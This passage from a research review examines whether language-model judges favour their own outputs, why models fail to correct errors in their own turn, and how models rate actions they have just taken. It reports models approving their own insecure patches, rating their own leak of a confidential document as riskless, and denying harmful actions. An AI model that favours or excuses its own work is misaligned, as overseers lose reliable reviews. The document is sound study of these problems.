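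A judge doesn't need to name a text's author to prefer its own writing, however. A model might recognise a text as its own without knowing its own name or how other models write. Bai and colleagues therefore also asked models a yes-or-no question, whether they had written a given text. Average accuracy was 82% on short texts and 72% on long ones. Both scores are below the 90% that a model would get by always answering "no", since nine in ten texts came from other models. Answering "yes" to a random tenth of the texts would score 82%.

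### Why pairs and single texts give opposite answers

GPT-4 recognised its own summary when it saw two side by side, and most failures to recognise a model's own text come from tests that show one text at a time. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same code. Five commercial models solved short Python problems and then tried to identify their own solutions.

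When models were shown one solution at a time, their answers mostly reflected how often each model said "yes" to having written any solution. GPT-5 never said "yes" in 1,668 attempts, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash said "yes" to between 58% and 97% of solutions. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on its own solutions and its accuracy on other models' solutions. The models scored between 49% and 58% on every benchmark, and guessing would score 50%.

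When a model had to pick which of two solutions it had written, its accuracy depended on which model wrote the other one. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified its own code 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 but only 32% of the time against GPT-5, which is much worse than guessing. The models mostly picked the longer and better documented solution as their own. This helped Claude Haiku against DeepSeek, which writes less, but misled it against GPT-5, which documents its code more fully. Across 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one.

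To test this, Barkhordar and Thapa normalised the code. A program removed all comments, type annotations and docstrings (short descriptions at the top of functions), gave local variables neutral names such as `v_0`, and formatted every solution in the same way. The solutions passed the same tests as before.

| Model | Opponent | Own solution longer | Found own code, original | Found own code, normalised |
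|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 82% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53% | 50% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 31% | 57% |

With the code normalised, GPT-5 no longer seemed good at recognising its own solutions, and DeepSeek no longer seemed bad at it. Claude Haiku stayed below chance because it kept choosing the longer solution, and GPT-5's code was still longer without its documentation. The normalised code did contain clues to its author, but the models did not use them when asked to recognise their own work. A simple classifier trained on short runs of characters told GPT-5's normalised solutions from Grok's 94% of the time.

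St. Amand and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in ordinary text. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code, and asked about authorship and quality in nearly identical prompts. When models compared two texts, how often they preferred their own accounted for between 61% and 89% of the variation in how often they recognised it, depending on the type of task. Models were nearly perfect at telling their own text from a much weaker model's, but did worse than chance against much stronger models, because they tended to claim the stronger model's text as their own.

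If a model labels whichever text looks better as its own, its preference causes the apparent recognition, which is the reverse of what Panickssery and colleagues proposed. Their check on the quality of the retrained models' summaries does not rule this out for a model that has not been retrained.

The shortcut may not explain all of the recognition. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurate each model would be on pairs if its opponent had the same rating on Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots. For 17 of 23 model set-ups, the estimated accuracy was still clearly above chance. But two models with equal ratings can perform differently on a given kind of task, and they can write in visibly different styles.

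### Recognition inside the model

A model might hold information about authorship that it doesn't use in its answer. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in the hidden states of three open-weight models, the long lists of numbers that a model computes before it produces its next token. When shown a single text and asked whether they had written it, the three models averaged between 39% and 49% accuracy. But their hidden states were structured differently for their own texts than for others. Zhou and colleagues built a program that compared each new text's hidden state with both structures, predicted who had written the text, and altered the state so that the model would give that answer. The three models' accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88%.

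Here the added program recognises the text, using labelled examples. The result shows that the information needed for recognition is present, as the character-based classifier did for code, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it judges.

Within a single conversation, a model may have a clue other than style to whether it wrote a piece of text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the unrelated word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's turn and then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. Lindsey repeated the test after adding the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activations (its hidden states at an intermediate stage of the computation) at a point before the word appeared. This time the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have compared the word with its own earlier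 computations. Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable, and a judge that reads the text in a fresh context has no earlier computations to compare it with.

### The case for familiarity

The rival account that Wataoka and colleagues proposed in October 2024 needs no sense of authorship, only a preference for text with low perplexity. To compute perplexity, a researcher feeds a finished text to the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

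perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose the coding agent compares two docstrings for `total`, and each word is one token. For "Return the sum", the agent gives the words probabilities of 0.25, 0.625 and 0.8. Their product is 0.125, the inverse of that is 8, and the cube root of 8 gives a perplexity of 2. This means the agent was on average as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely words. For another model's "Tot everything up", the probabilities are 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, so the product is 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. Both docstrings are correct, but the agent would probably have written the first. If it prefers text with low perplexity, it will choose its own docstring, and it would do so just as readily if another model had written the same words.

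Wataoka and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 conversations in which a person had compared two models' answers. They first measured self-preference as how much more often a model agreed with people when they preferred its answer than when they preferred the other model's. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second, and this gap of 52 points was the largest among eight judges.

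They then computed the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair, grouped the pairs by that difference, and compared how often judges and people chose the first answer in each group. Five of the six models they could test clearly favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four of those favoured it more strongly than people did. Next they separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose the first answer about equally often in both sets. If those judges had favoured their own text because it was theirs, their choices should have differed between the two sets.

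This is the most direct evidence for familiarity, but Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with by far the strongest self-preference, so the test relies on small open models from 2023. One of these, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did yet slightly underrated its own, so familiarity evidently doesn't always lead to self-preference. The researchers later found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low perplexity more than people did, but they could not link this to self-preference because the data included no human votes on those models' own answers.

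The experiment also shows only a correlation, because nobody changed an answer's perplexity while keeping everything else fixed. Predictable text may have other features that judges favour. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues found that a judge's self-preference also depends on the data used in its post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. This would fit the familiarity explanation, since training affects which text is predictable to a model.

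### Rewording the answer

If recognition drives self-preference, disguising who wrote an answer should weaken that preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model picked an option and gave a short reason, then judged its own answer against another model's. The researchers focused on pairs in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In these pairs, judges that identified an answer as their own were also more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

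Mahbub and Feng then had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. People who compared the two versions saw no difference in quality. The table shows the effect on four of the judges.

| Judge | Identified its own answer, before and after | Rejected its own wrong answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8% → 7% | 27% → 34% |
| Kimi K2 | 67% → 66% | 29% → 32% |
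| gpt-oss-20b | 76% → 73% | 28% → 31% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46% → 43% | 61% → 64% |

Mahbub and Feng found that replacing two words with synonyms in a judge's own wrong answers made every judge a little better at rejecting them. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither of the answers being compared, so a drop in the quality of the edited answers can't explain most of the change. They concluded that the edits worked by hiding who wrote the answers.

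Mistral-Small doesn't fit that conclusion well. It hardly ever identified its own answer, but it chose its own wrong answer in 73% of these pairs. It also gained the most from the synonyms, although its recognition barely changed. Familiarity is another possible explanation. Mahbub and Feng chose synonyms partly because research on detecting machine-written text had found that small edits raise a model's perplexity more for its own text than for other text. The edits therefore make the judge's answer less familiar to the judge in particular, which would lower its preference for that answer whether or not it recognised the answer as its own.

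Mahbub and Feng also had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Recognition and harmful self-preference both increased, even though removing the difference in style should have reduced self-preference. The researchers suggest that the judge relied on the only remaining difference, the option each answer had chosen, and favoured the answer whose option it agreed with. The judge may also have weakened the rival's argument while rewording it.

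In a further test, the researchers swapped the explanations, so that the rival's option came with reasoning in the judge's style and the judge's option came with the rival's reasoning. The three stronger judges became more willing to accept the correct option, which they had originally rejected, when its explanation was in their own words. The two weaker judges became more likely to keep their original wrong option when it came with the rival's reasoning. For the stronger judges at least, both familiar wording and agreement with the conclusion influenced the verdict.

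Replacing words with synonyms is practical, but it also alters answers that should win. Across all pairs with one correct answer, six of nine judges became more accurate. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the original five judges, lost 2.8 percentage points of accuracy.

### Steering the judge from inside

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, changed the judge's internal activations instead of the text. They had Llama-3.1-8B compare its news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and used the majority vote of three other models to decide which summary was better. They averaged the judge's activations over cases where it wrongly chose its own summary, and separately over cases where it voted without bias. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal space that should correspond to self-preference. They added this vector to the activations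 during new judgments, and also made a second kind of vector by searching for the direction that most effectively changed the biased votes.

When authorship was hidden, both kinds of vector reversed 97% of the biased votes, while a prompt that warned the judge about the bias reversed none. But the vector made from averages also reversed 87% of the votes in which the judge had rightly chosen its own summary. In the earlier example of 100 pairs of functions, the agent votes for its own broken function 18 times and for its own working one 63 times. At these rates, steering with that vector would correct about 17 of the 18 wrong votes but also reverse about 55 of the 63 right ones.

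A vector like that pushes the judge towards the other summary regardless of which is better, so it does not isolate a bias. The vector found by search was more selective but still reversed 47% of the justified votes. Ordinary fine-tuning on good and bad votes corrected only half of the biased votes, but it spoiled just 11% of the justified ones. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may not lie along a single direction. Their vector also came from examples of preference rather than recognition, so even if it had worked perfectly, it would not have shown whether the judge knew which summary was its own.

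### Telling the judge who wrote it

Panickssery and colleagues also labelled each summary with its author, leaving the text unchanged, and sometimes swapped the labels so that the judge's own summary carried another author's name. On XSUM, GPT-4 gave its own summary an average probability of 0.73 with the right labels and 0.32 with the wrong ones, so a false label could outweigh the text. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap lowered the average only from 0.94 to 0.89.

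*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026) took writing style out of the comparison by having models select text instead of writing it. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models then scored the unlabelled selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. For each judge, the researchers paired selections that it had scored about equally and showed them again, labelled as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false.

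Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Which model had actually made the selection had no detectable effect. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six both raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

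Familiarity can't explain this result, because the selection was the same under both labels. However, the label didn't always raise scores. When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. And in tests where models rated actions instead of texts, Khullar and colleagues found that stating who the author was had very little effect.

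A model's preference can also depend on which model it is told it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked chatbots to put one of two model names beside words such as "love" and "war". On its public website, GPT-4o matched "GPT" with the good words and "Gemini" with the bad ones in 98% of cases. Through the developer interface, the figure was 53%, about the rate expected by chance. Lehr and colleagues suspected that the website's hidden instructions include the model's name and that the developer interface omits it. When they supplied the name themselves, the figure rose to 94%. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it favoured "GPT" in only 0.2% of cases.

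These assigned identities had small effects on more practical decisions. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it gave a job candidate who praised GPT an average rating of 5.17 and one who praised Gemini 4.98. When it was told that it was Gemini, it rated them 5.05 and 5.12. The experiments concern names, and the models never judged their own writing. They are relevant to self-critique because a judge will act on an identity or authorship label that someone gives it, true or false, which is different from recognising its own text unaided.

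### What recognition adds once style is controlled

Barkhordar and Thapa designed their test of self-preference so that differences in quality would cancel out. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 solved the same problems, then both judged the same pairs of solutions in the same order, without being told which model wrote each one. Barkhordar and Thapa told them to judge correctness first and ignore comments and formatting. If Claude's solutions are better, both judges should choose them equally often, so any gap in how often they do is their combined self-preference. A neutral third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also judged the pairs, to suggest which of the two was responsible for the gap.

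Claude Haiku chose its own solution 75.2% of the time. Gemini chose Claude's solution 63.4% of the time and DeepSeek 64.2%, so nearly all of the gap came from Claude. The gap was just as large when both solutions passed the tests or both failed.

Much of this was a preference for docstrings. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. It still chose the documented solution 76% of the time when judging Gemini's code against DeepSeek's. Claude showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which is also documented. Once the code was normalised, Claude chose its own solution 47.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for Gemini and 43.5% for DeepSeek. None of these differences was statistically significant. Only 184 pairs still differed after normalisation, so the test could have missed a bias of a few percentage points.

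The results were similar for story selections without labels. Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average, Kimi K2.6 by more than one point, but most of the other judges also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the advantage judges gave their own selections was 0.003 points. As with the code, the selections differed recognisably between models. A simple classifier could tell which of the ten models had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

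In these two experiments, untrained recognition added nothing measurable to self-preference once the texts no longer differed in style. Neither experiment looks closely at large models judging their own wrong answers, where the evidence for favouritism is strongest. The excess that Roytburg and colleagues found there may still involve style, which they did not remove. Most of Barkhordar and Thapa's judges were small or fast models, and the code they judged averaged between 7 and 20 lines. GPT-5 showed no self-preference against DeepSeek in that experiment, even on the original code, with all three judges choosing GPT-5's solution about 71% of the time. Yet GPT-5 was far more lenient with its own failures in the harder programming test by Pombal and colleagues. A preference for docstrings seems unlikely to explain that leniency, because the question there is whether code passes a particular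 test. GPT-5 may instead judge its mistakes to be correct for the same reasons it made them.

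## Why a model corrects an error in the user's turn but not in its own

Recognition and familiarity both depend on an output's wording, but a model may also respond differently to the same words depending on whose turn they appear in. Tsui tested this with Self-Correction Bench, the source of the earlier example in which a model corrected "1 + 1 is 3" only in the user's turn. The benchmark puts the same error, word for word, in each turn, so wording can't explain any difference in the result.

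### One error in two places

Each question in the benchmark comes with a wrong answer, which Tsui used in two tests. In the first, the wrong answer opens the assistant's turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. In the second, the wrong answer follows the question in the user's turn, and the model replies in a new turn. Tsui counted how often the model reached the right final answer.

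The self-correction blind spot is the share of a model's accuracy that disappears when the error moves from the user's turn to the model's own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's turn and 28% of the time when it is in its own. The blind spot is 1 − 0.28 / 0.80 = 0.65, or 65%. A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and a negative value means it does better with errors in its own turn.

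The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when a model corrects few errors in the user's turn. On the hardest of Tsui's datasets, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 18% of cases when the error was in the user's turn and 2% when it was in its own, a blind spot of 89%. Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% and 15%, a smaller blind spot of 75%, although its drop of 46 percentage points was nearly three times Llama's drop of 16.

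The two tests differ in where the model has to respond from, as well as in whose turn contains the error. When the error is in its own turn, the model is partway through an answer and can simply end it, whereas an error in the user's turn requires it to start a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two differences and therefore makes no claim about authorship. Neither test includes an instruction to check the answer, so the benchmark measures whether a model corrects itself unprompted. A coding agent that has to review `total` has at least been told to look for faults.

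### How large the gap is

The benchmark has three datasets. The first contains 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed. The second contains 1,313 school math word problems from GSM8K. GPT-4.1 put one mistake into each worked solution, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer. The third contains 448 solutions to harder problems, with real errors from language models.

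Tsui tested 14 open-weight models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer. The table gives their average accuracy, including on a third test in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn.

| Dataset | Error in user's turn | Error in own turn | Error in own turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Word problems, inserted mistakes | 88% | 18% | 80% |
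| Harder problems, models' mistakes | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across models and datasets, but models differed greatly. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%. The effect also appeared outside mathematics, with an average blind spot of 62.8% in four models that Tsui tested on logic puzzles and on tracking shuffled objects.

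Most commercial models could not be tested because their providers don't let developers write the opening of the assistant's turn. Two that could be, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when it was in its own.

### Training data with few corrections

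Tsui attributes this difference to post-training data, which rarely includes answers that correct a mistake midway. People who write example answers or choose between models' answers prefer polished text with no false starts, and much of the synthetic training data imitates that text. The data therefore includes many replies to users' mistakes but hardly any examples of a model correcting its own.

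To check this, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm", in eight training datasets. In five ordinary datasets, the typical example contained none and the 95th percentile was one. Two large datasets written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170, partly because reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers. On the word problems, the models themselves produced 179.5% more of these words when the error was in the user's turn than when it was in their own.

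Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces that included corrections. More than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, yet the model's average blind spot on the three datasets fell by 76.0%. Since the traces taught it little mathematics, the model had probably learned a general habit of rechecking what it had written.

Part of that reduction comes from the denominator of the ratio, which is the model's accuracy when the error is in the user's turn. After the training, this accuracy fell on two of the three datasets, including from 65% to 56% on the word problems. A lower denominator shrinks the measured blind spot even if self-correction does not improve. Most of the reduction is still a real gain, because accuracy on the same problems rose from 2% to 36% when the error was in the model's own turn.

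The experiment shows that examples of correction can remove most of the blind spot. It is weaker evidence that a lack of such examples caused the blind spot, since a fix can work without reversing the original cause.

Results from reasoning models, which have seen many corrections in training, support the explanation. Their blind spots were small, and sometimes negative. Tsui compared two Llama models with versions that DeepSeek had trained further on 600,000 reasoning traces. The retrained versions had blind spots 84.1% smaller on average. Qwen3 models can run with or without written reasoning, and the same weights had the blind spot only with reasoning off, so training on corrections doesn't remove the problem in every mode.

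### Why "Wait" works

Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" helped less. With "Wait", models without written reasoning came close to the accuracy of their reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy when the error was in its own turn rose from 57% to 90%, compared with 91% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

On the trivial questions, models probably fail to correct their own errors because the most likely next step after "The answer is 3." is to end the turn. Adding "Wait" prevents this, because the model then has to continue a sentence that usually leads to rechecking the answer. Reasoning models often write "Wait" themselves. QwQ-32B, for example, began its continuation with "Wait," on 73% of the word problems.

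The benchmark can't measure how often adding "Wait" makes a model abandon a correct answer, because every item contains an error. A model that changed its answer whenever it saw the word would score well. A developer who added "Wait" to all of an agent's outputs would also need to know how often the agent abandons correct answers.

### Changing the turn from inside the model

Tsui also looked for a trace of the turn in the activations of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each word problem, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's own turn and once with it in the user's. The average difference between the two is what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction:

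direction = average of (activations in own turn − activations in user's turn)

Subtracting this direction while a model processes an error in its own turn should make its internal state more like it would be if the error were in the user's turn. Tsui subtracted one to five times the direction at a single layer and let the model continue.

On the word problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 2% to 26% with the direction at three times its original strength, and to 31% at five times. Qwen's rose from 19% to 31% and 61% at the same strengths. A random direction of the same size had little effect on these problems. The original direction also helped on other datasets, so it is not tied to the content of the word problems. At the highest strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before it corrected the error, as though a user's message had just ended.

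However, steering restored only part of the lost accuracy, since Llama scored 65% and Qwen 90% when the error was in the user's turn. When Tsui raised the steering strength from three to five, Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions fell from 49% to 27%.

"Wait" doesn't seem to work by making the error look like the user's. Tsui found that it moved the activations along the steering direction by less than a tenth of the average difference between the turns, whereas steering needed two or three times that difference to have a clear effect. Perhaps "Wait" works through associations from ordinary text in which the word introduces a change of mind.

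### Correcting an answer without naming the error

In a rival explanation, the role label is the main cause and "Wait" is incidental. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026; a different group from the two Chen groups already discussed) studied agents that write their reasoning in blocks marked as thoughts. They inserted a false claim into such a block, for instance that 5 × 16 is 96, and kept the tasks in which the agent continued for two turns without pointing out the error. They then asked the agent to check its reasoning and explicitly identify any wrong result.

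Some runs included a second copy of the claim under a different label, as a user's message, a calculator's result or an entry in the system's memory. The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 tasks in most of them, and measured how often the agent named the claim and rejected it. In 10 of the 12, at least one new label significantly increased this rate, and the significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

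The table gives the results for two models in mathematics. "Named" means the agent explicitly rejected the false claim, and "answered" means its final answer was right.

| What accompanied the request to audit | Qwen2.5-72B named | Qwen2.5-72B answered | Llama-3.3-70B named | Llama-3.3-70B answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 17% | 77% | 0% | 70% |
| Claim as a user's message | 43% | 87% | 60% | 80% |
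| The same message, opening with "Wait," | 40% | 80% | 57% | 73% |
| Claim as a calculator's result | 43% | 77% | 3% | 87% |
| Claim as a memory entry | 70% | 80% | 87% | 57% |

The new labels made the agents far more likely to name the error, but none of the changes in final answers was statistically significant. Without relabelling, Llama named none of the false claims and still gave the right answer 70% of the time, so it must often have recalculated the result without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong. Chen, Su and colleagues conclude that the agents could check the claim but did not treat a passage in their own reasoning as a separate statement they could reject. General warnings did not help Qwen do this. When told that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it named the false claim only 3% of the time.

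Naming the error matters for an agent that has to log its mistakes or warn other agents about them, but it may not matter for one that only has to return working code. Tsui measured final answers, so the large increases in this experiment are not estimates of the same blind spot.

The evidence that the role is responsible is also mixed. A second copy of the claim inside the thought block raised Qwen's rate of naming it only from 17% to 23%, so repetition explains little of the effect. Setting the copy apart with brackets or neutral tags, without giving it a new role, raised the rate to 33–40%. A system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory" reached only 30%, so the system role did no better than a plain boundary unless the tag also had a meaningful name. Calling the text a memory seems to matter at least as much as moving it out of the assistant's turn.

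In another test, however, position did affect answers. Chen, Su and colleagues gave Qwen false claims about problems it had already solved. It adopted about 83% of the claims placed among its own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of those from outside. This is hard to reconcile with the 77% of right answers in the audit experiment, though the tasks and prompts were different. A single instruction to trust the memory entry without checking it was enough to raise the adoption rate for outside claims from 3.3% to 70%.

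The claim that "Wait" is incidental is based on the third row of the table, where the word had no added effect in a user's message. There, it is just the first word of something the model reads, and the model is about to start a new reply anyway. Tsui put the word at the end of the model's own text, where the model must continue from it, so the two experiments don't conflict. Tsui also found that "Wait" hardly moves activations along the role direction, which suggests that both the label and the word can matter.

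### A theory of growing errors

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, tried to derive the blind spot mathematically. They started with how a small disturbance in a model's hidden state at one token affects the hidden state at the next. The Jacobian matrix describes this effect for each step, and multiplying these matrices gives the effect over a whole passage. The spectral radius of the product, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If the same product acts on a disturbance repeatedly, the disturbance eventually dies out when ρ is below 1 and can grow when ρ is above 1.

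Their main theorem is that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. The idea is that when ρ is this high, an error in the model's own text keeps influencing later predictions, so the model grows more confident in it. They report ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models with blind spots above 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%.

A second theorem concerns words like "Wait". Let κ be the size of the disturbance that the word causes, relative to the size of the hidden state and the disturbance together. The word restores self-correction if

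κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Petrova and Vejsiu put κ for "Wait" at 0.243. With ρ = 0.95, the threshold is 0.05 / 1.95, about 0.026, so "Wait" exceeds it. But by their first theorem, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word would meet the condition. They call the condition vacuous there and conclude that such a model first needs reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outcomes. Tsui, however, found that "Wait" worked on ordinary models with no further training.

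The proof also doesn't match the experiment it is meant to explain. It treats the model's own error as a disturbance in the hidden state and the user's error as a piece of text. In Tsui's benchmark, the experimenter inserts both errors as text, in the same words. The measurements also raise doubts. Petrova and Vejsiu report a blind spot of 64.5% for their four models before any treatment, exactly Tsui's average for 14 models, but their separate figures for the four average only 36%. The theory may describe how errors spread through a text, but the paper gives little reason to prefer it to Tsui's explanation.

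### Errors that models make themselves

All these experiments on position used errors that someone else had inserted into the model's turn. An experimenter can choose mistakes that the model can correct, but a model's own mistakes tend to occur where its knowledge or reasoning is weakest. The 64.5% average is therefore not an estimate of how often models overlook their own errors in practice, as Tsui points out.

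To study natural errors, Tsui took wrong answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had given to mathematical and factual questions and had not corrected. The models' accuracy in their own turn was therefore zero by definition, so Tsui could not use the formula. Tsui instead showed each model its own wrong answer in the user's turn, and the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

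Even when both kinds of error were placed in the user's turn, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from inserted errors far more often than from its own. It recovered from 65% of the mistakes that GPT-4.1 had inserted into word problems, but from only 10% of its own mistakes in one collection of mathematical errors. The problems in that collection were harder, but excluding its two most difficult sources raised the figure only to 12%.

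Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. For the remaining errors, the model may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have had it and still failed to use it when the error was in the user's turn. Some of the successes may have come from luck on a second attempt rather than from the change of turn. The test covered only small models, so it doesn't show how large the share would be for stronger ones.

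*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests why that share might not grow with ability. In its comparison, weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The proposed explanation, the error depth hypothesis, is that strong models avoid shallow errors, so the errors they do make are harder to correct.

### Early mistakes that lead to more

An older paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), seems to point the other way. It found that models could recognise most of their false statements when they saw them in a new conversation. The researchers asked 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime or whether a series of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always said "Yes" or "No" before doing any of the steps needed to find the answer, and then justified whatever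 they had said.

In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. Asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Zhang, Press and colleagues call this snowballing, because the first wrong word led to a further error the model would not otherwise have made. In new conversations, ChatGPT identified 67% of the false claims in its own explanations, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The 2024 version of the paper adds a result of 94% for Llama-2-70B-chat.

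These rates are far above Tsui's 4.3% to 10.8%, but the tasks are very different. Tsui's models had to find the fault in a complete answer and then solve the problem. The models in the snowballing study only had to judge one claim that the researchers had already picked out, such as whether 3 divides 10733. The questions were also designed so that a wrong answer would come with a claim that was easy to check. Because every claim was false, a model inclined to answer "no" would have scored well. Recognising that the claim is false also doesn't solve the original problem, since a number without that factor may still have others.

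The best evidence that the early commitment caused many of these errors is that the models made fewer of them when they reasoned first. When told to think step by step, ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered all the questions in one of the three sets correctly, and their error rates in the other two fell to at most 10% and 30%. But they still made snowballing errors when an early reasoning step was wrong. The published version also included harder questions that each combined three of the originals, and both models got more than half of those wrong despite the instruction.

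Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested the same explanation by correcting the first mistake. They collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced that fact with the correct one, let the model continue, and checked whether the rest of the answer still contained errors. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

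Later errors fell by about as much when Sadi and colleagues substituted a different wrong fact as when they substituted the correct one, so the drop is not strong evidence that the model knew better and was only staying consistent with its first mistake. When they asked the questions afresh, the models gave the right answer to only 2 of the 111. The first fact clearly shaped what followed, but in nearly all cases the models had no correct answer to return to. Sadi and colleagues attributed an error to commitment only if the correct fact removed all the later errors and the model also knew the answer when asked separately. Only 1 of the 111 met both conditions.

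That figure is no more general than the 87% for GPT-4. Sadi and colleagues tested obscure facts, where they acknowledge suppressed knowledge is least likely to be found, and 72 of the 111 answers came from a single 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang, Press and colleagues instead chose questions for which a quick guess is often wrong but the supporting claim is easy to check.

An agent probably makes both kinds of error. If the coding agent knows where `range(n)` stops but failed to apply the rule, moving `total` into a user turn may be enough for it to notice the bug. If it has the rule wrong, the loop will look correct to it in either turn.

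## Rating an action the model has just taken

In March 2026, Khullar and colleagues studied how models review work they have just done, rather than errors an experimenter has inserted. They had ten models rate code patches and computer actions for correctness or risk, and in many of the tests the model had produced the patch or action itself. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates an action more favourably when the conversation presents the action as its own than when the same action appears in a fresh context.

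### The same patch in three formats

To test ratings of correctness, the researchers used SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source software projects. They picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, because these tend to produce patches that look right but aren't. They used each project's own tests to check whether a patch was correct. The models rated patches on a ten-point scale, using the same marking guide whether they gave the rating in the same turn as the patch, in a later turn or in a fresh context.

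In other tests, models rated the risk of patches with known security flaws or decided whether to approve them. In the computer tasks, they rated actions such as following links in emails and responding to pop-ups. All the models showed the bias, though not on every task. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it was presented as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of sending a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when it had apparently just sent the document itself. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

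These computer-use results may overstate the bias a little. Models sometimes refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, or substituted a safer one, and the researchers left those cases out.

### Wrong patches gain the most

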